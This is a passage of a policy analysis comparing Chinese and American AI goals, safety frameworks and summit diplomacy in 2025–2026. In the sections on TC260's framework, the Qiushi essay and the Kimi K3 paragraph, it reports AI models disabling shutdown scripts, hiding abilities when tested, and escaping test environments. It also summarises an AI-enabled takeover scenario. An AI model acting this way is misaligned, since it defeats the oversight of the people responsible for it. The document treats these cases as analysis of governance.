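Neither of Xinhua's reports on the July session says what the 2027 goal requires. The goal may be more definite than it appears, since military planners could have a secret list of capabilities to acquire. The 2035 goal is looser still, because officials need only declare modernisation "basically" complete, and a force that counts as modern today may not in 2035 if other armies have advanced.

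Xi said that combat capability was the ultimate objective and test of military modernisation. This makes the military goals more dependent on rivals than most of the civilian ones. A factory that uses AI to halve its defects is better off whatever happens abroad, but an army's fighting strength is relative to its opponent's. A Chinese AI system that took ten seconds to identify a target would be fast enough against an enemy that needed a minute, but too slow against one that needed five seconds. American planners have the same reason to respond when the PLA improves, and each side's progress makes the other's goal harder to reach.

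Xinhua also writes that China's defence policy is defensive and that the military's ultimate goal is to safeguard peace. In principle, a purely defensive force would be large enough once it could deter any attack. But Xinhua doesn't say how large that is, and the size needed would rise with the strength of possible attackers.

The one firm constraint is Xi's insistence on the party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces, which limits who may direct the PLA's AI but not how powerful that AI may become. The party enforces this leadership through political training and anti-corruption investigations that have reached very senior officers.

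The civilian goals partly overlap with the military ones. At the same session, Xi called for the armed forces and civilian authorities to work more closely together, and told ministries and local governments to support the military strongly. Better domestic chips, one of the main aims of civilian AI policy, would also help the PLA.

### National rejuvenation by 2049

Xi presents these goals as steps toward "national rejuvenation" (*minzu fuxing*, 民族复兴). He told the Politburo in July 2026 that military modernisation would support it, and the previous year's AI programme belongs to the same project of modernising the country. Rejuvenation refers to the party's account of modern history, in which foreign powers humiliated a great civilisation from the 1840s onward and the party is restoring it to its proper place. The target date is 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, though official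 texts often say only the middle of the century.

If China wants AI only as a means to other goals, it might at some point have enough of it. A government that wanted AI to support an ageing population could stop once its hospitals and pension system worked well, even if American models were far ahead. The purposes Ding described at Davos and the AI Plus usage targets both fit this view. On this view, China would have no reason to build AGI for its own sake or to build it first.

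How much AI China needs depends on what rejuvenation requires, though, and parts of that goal are measured against other countries. In the 2017 congress report Xi said that by mid-century China would lead in "composite national strength and international influence", using the same word for leading, *lingxian* (领先), that the State Council had used that year for its 2030 AI goal. If China's leaders come to believe that AI decides which country is strongest, they will think China must lead in AI to lead in national strength. Xi moved some way towards that belief in 2018, when he said that AI was having a profound influence on the structure of international politics and economics.

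Other parts of rejuvenation can be completed. The party treats unification with Taiwan as a requirement of rejuvenation, and unification either happens or does not. Prosperity for the whole population is a matter of degree, but it does not depend on anyone else being poorer.

The 2049 date therefore leaves China's AI goals open-ended. It gives officials a long schedule, with steps in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and a reason to treat each step as preparation for the next. It also gives them grounds to put off an expensive race for AGI, since leaders planning for 2049 have time to let others try an uncertain approach first. Chinese leaders would find it hard to stay patient if they became convinced that an American lead in AI would be permanent.

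## Chinese official statements on safety and human control

Xi's calls for an advantage in AI came with the condition that the technology be controllable. Most major Chinese texts on AI since 2017 include a similar condition. If anything limits China's open-ended goals, it is probably this requirement, provided that officials back it with checks and consequences.

### Two meanings of "controllable"

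*Kekong* (可控, "controllable") usually appears in one of two set phrases. *Anquan kekong* (安全可控, "safe and controllable") describes AI that does no harm and that people can direct, correct or switch off. *Zizhu kekong* (自主可控, "independent and controllable") describes technology that China can make and run even if foreign suppliers cut the country off.

Chen and Gu use "controllability" in two senses in their *Global Times* article. They write that the government's guidelines on AI agents make "safety and controllability" a basic principle, and they quote Zhang Jianzhong, founder of the chip company Moore Threads, who wants AI development to rest on "independence and controllability". The principle for agents might lead a company to hold back a product it can't supervise, while Zhang's is a reason to build more chips sooner.

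The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese officials can list trade sanctions as an *anquan* problem alongside rogue software. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, calls for AI to stay under human control at all times. Its catalogue of risks also includes the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. The obvious remedy for that risk is to develop Chinese AI faster.

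### From social risks to loss of control

In the 2017 plan, the State Council told officials to guard against AI's risks while developing it vigorously, and to ensure that its development was "safe, reliable, and controllable". It was concerned mainly with social risks, such as lost jobs, invasions of privacy and strains on the law and international relations. The plan's goal was for China to have its first AI laws and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI security, by 2025. China met this goal in part, with rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI but no general AI law.

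Human control became a diplomatic theme in October 2023, when China published its Global AI Governance Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for its overseas infrastructure programme, as Liu and Xu recount in a Chinese university journal. In this non-binding initiative, China asked developers everywhere to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also objected to countries using technological monopolies to obstruct others' AI, a clear reference to American export controls. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, is also non-binding and has 13 points. The one on safety calls for risk assessments, graded management and shared information about threats. Most of the others cover spreading AI through infrastructure, open-source software and help for poorer countries.

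Chinese regulators went into more detail at home. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces changes between versions of a framework that the committee TC260 writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In September 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A year later it added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

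In the third version, released on 14 September 2026, the committee could cite reports instead of hypothetical cases. A special box described models that reportedly disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into a real outside system to improve their scores. The committee also wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models recursively improving themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will escape human prediction and control.

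The committee's document gives a serious account of the problem, but it also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It describes preventing risk as the starting point and purpose of the committee's work, without saying whether innovation or risk prevention should give way when they conflict. Regulators are to be tolerant of research and use, and to set up "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies may make mistakes. The committee calls this style of regulation *suixing banpao* (随行伴跑), or running alongside. Regulators working this way can warn or steer a company but are poorly placed to make it stop.

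The committee wants officials to grade risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and then to choose measures to match. The intelligence grade is the closest any of these texts comes to a capability threshold. But a threshold would limit development only if some grade required developers to stop, and in stating this principle the committee asks only for suitable countermeasures.

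It is also unclear whether anyone could apply a strict threshold yet. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Without those tests, regulators would depend largely on what companies tell them.

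### The security minister and the promised law

The day before the committee published its third framework, a magazine run by the internet regulator carried an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, calling for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chen, whose ministry handles intelligence and counter-espionage, wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply, which "poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily. He also warned about foreign spies who collect data with AI tools, Chinese users who paste sensitive material into foreign chatbots, and software that finds weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

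According to China Daily's account of his article, Chen's proposals included a supervision platform with early warnings, stronger security reviews, and specific laws on AI research, development, application and oversight. In that account, he does not discuss AI escaping human control. He treated controlling AI's risks and competing in AI as parts of the same job, and he also wanted more work on chips and basic software and called AI a strategic battleground among major powers.

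Other officials also promised laws. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would accelerate the legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. A law on research itself, like the one Chen proposed, could cover models that companies never release, which existing rules mostly do not cover. None of these officials gave a draft text or said what level of capability the law would restrict.

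### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much starker warning in its 22nd issue of the year. The essay, "How to respond to the real-world challenges of global AI governance" (如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战), appeared under the name Qing Yuan (青原). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even create major risks to human survival.

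An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. The Chinese phrase in the essay, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is a little looser than the English term, which is usually translated as *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸). As jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*, some Chinese readers take Qing Yuan's phrase to mean an "intelligence burst". But "intelligence explosion" fits the context better, because the preceding paragraph of Qing Yuan's essay says that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional assessment methods cannot predict the limits of their abilities.

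The passage on survival is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, including forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and military algorithms that leave commanders less time to think. Qing Yuan concluded that no country could handle such risks alone. The rest of the essay is mostly about slow negotiations, fragmented institutions, and the gap between rich and poor countries.

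Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet as authoritative as *Qiushi*, according to jacquesthibs. The TC260 committee had already written about risks to human survival and self-improving AI, but its readers are mostly engineers and compliance staff. *Qiushi* is written for party officials, who now know they may discuss the subject in these terms.

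It is harder to tell whose view the essay represents. *Qiushi* gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name for a group, as is common in Party publications. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website reran the first part of the essay in one of its own columns without softening the sentence on survival, so the editors probably stand behind it. Their approval carries less authority than a decision by the Politburo or the State Council.

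Set phrases help show which views China's leadership has adopted. A week after Xi's July speech in Shanghai, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses, and for AI to remain always under human control. TC260's committee used the same formula in September, and Qing Yuan used it in November. Xi had used the line about human control in Shanghai, so that line has his authority. The sentence about an intelligence explosion is not part of the formula, but if it appears in a Politburo readout or a State Council plan, that will be good evidence that the leadership has adopted the view.

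Qing Yuan's main complaint in the essay is that governance lags behind the technology. Qing Yuan recommends that governments close the gap by speeding up governance, through better tools for detecting risks, faster responses and safety tests built into the whole process. The essay does not call for slowing the technology, and its aim is for innovation and risk control to advance in step. Qing Yuan argues that companies should have "reasonable" room to experiment and that governments should draw safety red lines that nobody may cross, but doesn't specify where any of those lines should be.

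The proposed order of work also conflicts with the warning. Because countries disagree so much, Qing Yuan wants them to build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, before moving on to harder ones. This is reasonable diplomacy, but it leaves the danger to human survival until near the end, although Qing Yuan thinks the first signs of that danger are already visible.

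The July commentary in *Qiushi*, signed Zhong Yan (钟言), was blunter. Zhong was responding to an incident that month in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong wrote that refusing to develop or use AI was certainly not the answer to such risks, and that governance should move faster while development continued. Zhong faulted Europe for regulating so strictly that it hurt innovation, and the United States for paying too little attention to safety, citing the OpenAI incident as proof.

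Chinese media give space to people who want AI to slow down. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* published a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They discussed an international statement calling for a pause in the development of superintelligence. Zeng said that even a small mismatch between such a system's goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe as its abilities increased. He distinguished superintelligence from AGI, which he described as a tool with wide uses, at or near human level. On this view, China could build AGI and still support a halt before superintelligence, which would be a real limit on development. The central plans have not adopted Zeng's view.

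In October the Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, at a forum in Xiong'an, near Beijing. He said that slowing the race would require China and the United States to agree on what neither should do, because if either country refused to be bound, others would have little reason to slow down alone. The interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), shows that an outsider can make this case in the Chinese press. None of the official texts described here contains an offer to slow down if the United States does the same.

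### Two summits in autumn 2026

Chinese and American leaders had two chances that autumn to discuss such a bargain. After their September summit, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel doesn't restrict what either country builds, but it could help if one country's AI system attacked computers in the other, since each government would need to learn quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

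Xi and President Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after *Qiushi* published its essay. Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In China's account of the meeting, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Chinese officials also use at home.

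The American accounts differed and came mostly from remarks to journalists. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

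China's formula covers all AI, civilian and military, but it is so general that almost any government could claim to comply. Bessent's version covers only military decisions. An inspector could in principle find out whether an officer had to approve a strike, though "involved" could mean anything from choosing the target to looking briefly at a screen. Xi and President Biden set a firmer precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that commitment in their written accounts.

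Neither version would stop a laboratory from training a more capable model. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that large disagreements remained over AI chips and export controls, the dispute that most affects how fast China can train such models. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions that the two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which may in time give the guardrails some content.

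### What the rules can stop

China's strongest restriction on AI predates most of these statements and has more modest aims. In July 2023 the internet regulator and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. Article 17 requires companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, firms need the regulator's acceptance before they can release a chatbot to the Chinese public.

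The approval process has delayed products. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the regulator cleared a first group of services. The process later became routine. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year.

The measures also include a pause condition, which is rare in Chinese AI policy, but it is triggered by the content a model produces. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output and correct the model, and the regulator can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation. Technical requirements that TC260 published in 2024 tell companies to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful, and to ensure that at least 90 percent of sampled answers are acceptable. Chongqing's two binding AI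 indicators use the same percentages. The first category of unacceptable content in the requirements is anything that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state.

In the same requirements, the committee told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test or pass mark for these abilities. A model that is very good at deception could therefore pass every numerical check, even though a model could fail for answering questions about the party's history too freely.

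Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. This is a large gap if Qing Yuan is right about the danger, because AI systems that improve AI would first appear inside companies, where engineers use their strongest models for research before outsiders can see them. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The Interim Measures would not require either company to ask permission before trying recursive self-improvement.

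In May 2026, regulators went further with guidelines on AI agents. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They also named "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times. Following these instructions would sometimes require a developer to delay a product. But the guidelines are about how companies supervise agents, and a company could satisfy them with an agent of any capability as long as it had a working way to stop it.

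Open models are harder to stop, and TC260's committee acknowledges that users can strip out their safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy. Yet China encourages companies to publish their models. In August 2026, Chen and Gu praised Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), as the largest open model in the world. Reuters reported that in the same month K3 got around the controls on a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Despite official statements about keeping AI "under human control", China does not seem to have required anyone to show that K3 was controllable before its public release.

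The table compares the main texts by their power to hold back a model.

| Text | Main demand on safety | Standing | Power to hold back a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Ability to assess and control AI security by 2025 | State Council policy | None |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | AI always under human control | Diplomatic proposal | None |
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Security assessment and filing | Binding rules | Release to the Chinese public only |
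| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Risk assessment and shared information | Diplomatic proposal | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Graded risks, no loss of control | Guidance from a standards committee | None of its own |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Red lines, AI always under human control | Article in a party journal | None |

The texts on extreme risks cannot be used to block a model, and the Interim Measures, which can, mainly cover political content and other illegal material. No text in the table sets a capability limit for Chinese developers.

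### Sincerity, party control and diplomacy

There is good reason to think that Chinese concern about losing control of AI is real. The standards committee TC260 wrote about it in Chinese, for Chinese companies, two years before American warnings about extinction filled the news in September 2026. Its descriptions have become more precise with each version, and the latest draws on particular incidents. The text also has a section on models that hide their abilities from testers, which a diplomatic slogan would not have needed. In 2023, regulators kept Chinese chatbots off the market for months even though the country was anxious about having fallen behind ChatGPT.

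Critics reply that the party mainly wants to protect itself. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing more immediately fears that people will use AI to tear society apart. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control. The rules support these critics, since the numerical standards are for content. Chen's article also supports them, since almost all the threats it describes come from people using AI against the state.

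The Chinese Communist Party's desire for control is compatible with a sincere fear of rogue AI. Because the party insists on commanding the army, the courts and the press, it has an unusually strong reason to oppose an AI that obeys no one, which makes its promise of human control more believable. But an extremely powerful AI that reliably obeyed the party would also satisfy this interest, so it gives the party no reason to stop at any particular level of capability. The motive is also a poor guide to safety for everyone else, because people outside China, and many inside, have reasons to fear an AI that does exactly what the party asks.

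Calls for human control also serve China's diplomacy by letting officials present their country as the responsible power while the United States rejects global rules. These calls often come with complaints about export controls, as in the 2023 initiative and in Qing Yuan's essay, which blames "individual countries" for using national security as a pretext. When American companies proposed slowing down, the reaction in China was hostile. The *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times, and Thorbecke writes that China dismissed the wider alarm as "fearmongering".

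That reaction is revealing because a slowdown would have held back the leading American laboratories too. Chinese officials may have doubted that those laboratories would stop, or feared that a pause would keep China in second place. Either concern would be reasonable for a government that wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and either would give it a reason to pursue human control while developing AI at full speed. The promised AI law could change this approach if legislators gave regulators the power to examine models before release for dangerous abilities as well as forbidden content, and to order a company to stop training.

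## US documents on winning the race and keeping dominance

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). This goal has no date, measure or condition, whereas Chinese leaders have set a date for leading the world in AI and promise to keep it under human control.

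### Leadership before dominance

Trump had used the same two verbs in his first term, when he made it policy in February 2019 to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position" in AI research and use. Six years later he kept the verbs but replaced "leadership position" with "dominance." The new goal implies a wider gap, because a leader can have close followers, while a dominant country's rivals can't seriously contest its position.

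President Biden's officials had already begun to seek a wider lead in chips. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the government imposed broad controls on selling them to China. Both goals are relative to competitors, but only the old one was specific enough for officials to tell when they had met it.

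Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Its first objective was for the United States to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and it warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it moved slowly. Biden was blunter in his farewell address on 15 January 2025: "America — not China — must lead the world in the development of AI."

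Biden's goal, like Trump's, was relative and had no end date. The two presidents differed mainly in the conditions they attached. In the memorandum, Biden told the government's AI Safety Institute to try to test at least two of the most advanced models before their release, within 180 days and with the companies' agreement. In his farewell address, he warned that AI without safeguards could threaten Americans' rights, privacy and way of life. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In the January 2025 order, he told officials to look for obstacles to the new policy among the measures agencies had taken under Biden's order.

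### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission described AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest minds at every task. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the proposal as a leading example of the view the paper opposes.

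The proposal comes closer to a bounded goal than Trump's statements on dominance do. The United States could meet it by acquiring AGI, though people might dispute how to test for that, and it would still have AGI if China acquired it too. Only the word "racing" makes the goal relative, because it implies getting there first.

The original Manhattan Project shows that achieving AGI may settle little. The project met its goal when its scientists tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, President Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, and by 1967 the United States had more than 31,000 nuclear warheads. The commissioners seem to have expected AGI to be a milestone in a similar contest, since they wanted contracts large enough to match the goal of "U.S. AGI leadership".

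The Commission can only advise, so its proposal has less standing than an executive order. But it carries more weight than a Chinese professor's article, because Congress created the Commission to give such advice and leaders of both parties choose its members.

### Why dominance is never complete

Trump and his staff have repeated the January 2025 goal with little change. The opening sentence of his December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presents leadership in AI as a source of "dominance across many domains". A June 2026 White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) on another AI order describes the aim as a country that "continues to dominate globally".

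The goal of sustaining and enhancing a lead has no end point, because the United States would have to meet it again every year, however capable either side became. Suppose the United States scores 160 on a scale of AI capability and its nearest rival scores 100. If the rival gains 30 points next year, the United States must gain 30 to sustain its lead and more than 30 to enhance it. If the rival gains nothing, the United States can sustain its lead without any gain but must still gain points to enhance it.

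Trump has also set a harder standard. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from him calling for the country to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". By this standard, the United States would fall short as soon as a Chinese company released a model good enough to compete, even if American models were still better.

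Some of the contrast with China comes from the two countries' positions. A country in second place can set a date for catching up, but one that believes it is ahead has no such date to set. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump's order of June 2026, begins by claiming that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI. If China reaches its 2030 goal, its planners will be in the same position, and nothing in the 2017 plan would stop them from adopting the word "sustain" too. The dates in Chinese plans are therefore weaker evidence of restraint than they first appear.

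### What would count as winning

*Winning the Race*, the Action Plan of July 2025, says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It compares this race to the space race, which is a useful comparison because the space race had a finish. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. That goal had a deadline, anyone could check whether it had been met, and no later Soviet success could undo it.

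The Action Plan sets no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. It comes closest in stating that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. But an ecosystem's size could mean its number of companies, chips, models or users, and a country with the largest one can lose that position. In 2025, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, described winning as market share, with most of the world running on American chips and models. Market share can be measured and can't exceed 100 percent, but any share American companies gain is share that Chinese companies don't have, and neither the plan nor Trump's orders specify a share that would end the race.

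The plan includes allies in the victory, whereas Trump's January 2025 goal is American dominance, which allies could help sustain but not share.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined end, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. The only end they can identify for AI is a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a study by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), describes how a country might gain one. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research, so even a small lead grows faster and faster. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons and defences that rivals can't match. Finally, it threatens or attacks every other country to make them stop their AI programmes.

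A country could win that race permanently. That prospect would also terrify other countries, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that governments that believed in it would have a reason to start a war to prevent it. American officials have borrowed the idea of a race, but none of the goal statements quoted here from Trump's orders and the Action Plan mentions AGI or describes a point at which the race would be won for good.

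### Dated tasks in American plans

American texts, like Chinese ones, contain many smaller goals that officials can complete. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan and describes them as near-term goals that the government could conceivably carry out. One is to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from a federal guide to managing AI risk. Others are more about safety, including a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems and a requirement that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The plan also acknowledges that the workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood.

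The Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, has the clearest deadlines. Trump (2025) wrote in his order of 24 November, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that "America is in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. This goal is as open-ended as the others, but the tasks he set are specific. Within 60 days the energy secretary had to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, the energy department was to try to demonstrate an early version of its research platform on at least one of them.

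A White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the platform as "closed-loop", meaning that AI proposes an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the AI uses the results to propose the next one. Officials can check whether the platform works on a particular problem regardless of what Chinese laboratories have achieved. The Energy Department also announced a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, though there is no agreed way to measure the impact of science.

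These tasks serve roughly the same purpose as MIIT's product targets in China, giving officials something to finish while the main goal stays open-ended. But Trump's orders set no targets for AI usage or the value of the AI industry, so no large American goal resembles China's 90 percent usage rate or trillion-yuan industry.

### The Accord and the new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It followed a run of incidents in which models from three of them had reached or broken into systems outside their test environments. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

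- Internal controls are to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team is to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from all of them and oversee the repairs.

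The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

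The White House later added dates. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Anyone with access to the companies can check whether they have hired an auditor, so the first deadline is a bounded goal. The order is awkward because the auditors will start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against.

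The Accord is nearly the opposite of China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which are binding but exempt models that a company uses only internally. The American signatories promised controls starting in training, when a dangerous ability would first appear, but no official can block a model for breaking the promise. Neither document sets a level of capability at which a developer must stop. The American companies promised to fix the problems their auditors find, but they can keep training while they do so. Trump's June 2026 order has a similar gap. It calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and, according to a Lawfare analysis, the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

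On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing legal definition of AI. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis, also finds that legal definitions stay the same for now. The goal of American leadership in "Super Intelligence" is therefore the same as the old goal of leadership in AI, and the order doesn't commit the United States to building what researchers call superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses people at nearly everything.

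The definition of Super Intelligence could change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. A Chinese official who reads that the United States must lead the world in Super Intelligence may see a plan to build superintelligence first. Trump added to the confusion on 4 December, when he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care, then praised the new term as "much more accurate". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old name.

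### Human judgment in military decisions

The firmest American limits on AI concern weapons, and most of them predate Trump's second term. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A framework issued with Biden's October 2024 memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions critical to a president's choice to use nuclear weapons. That December, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

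These rules limit how the armed forces may use AI. The nuclear ones are quite precise, but the rules for drones require "appropriate" human judgment, which leaves the Pentagon to decide how much is needed. None of the rules restricts how capable military AI may become, and neither does the Chinese Communist Party's insistence on commanding its own army.

Trump's officials describe their military goal in terms of rank. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security directive the next month presented these agreements as making the US military "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". Xi wants a "world-class" force by mid-century, whereas the White House already claims first place, so it can only defend that position.

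| Goal | End date | Checkable level | Safe from a rival's progress | Stopping point or limit on means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden memorandum, 2024: lead the world's development of safe AI | No | No | No | Limit on means (AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy) |
| Commission, 2024: race to and acquire AGI | No | Partly | Mostly | Could end with AGI, but for the goal of AGI leadership |
| Trump order, January 2025: sustain and enhance dominance | No | No | No | None |
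| Action Plan, 2025: win the race | No | No | No | None |
| Genesis Mission, 2025: early platform at work on one challenge | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Energy Department: double the productivity of science in a decade | Yes | Only with a definition | Yes | None |
| Accord: safety teams and outside auditors by end of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limit on means, no stopping point |
| Accord: minimum standards for controls by 31 January 2027 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Limit on means, no stopping point |

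### Leading as a way to stay safe

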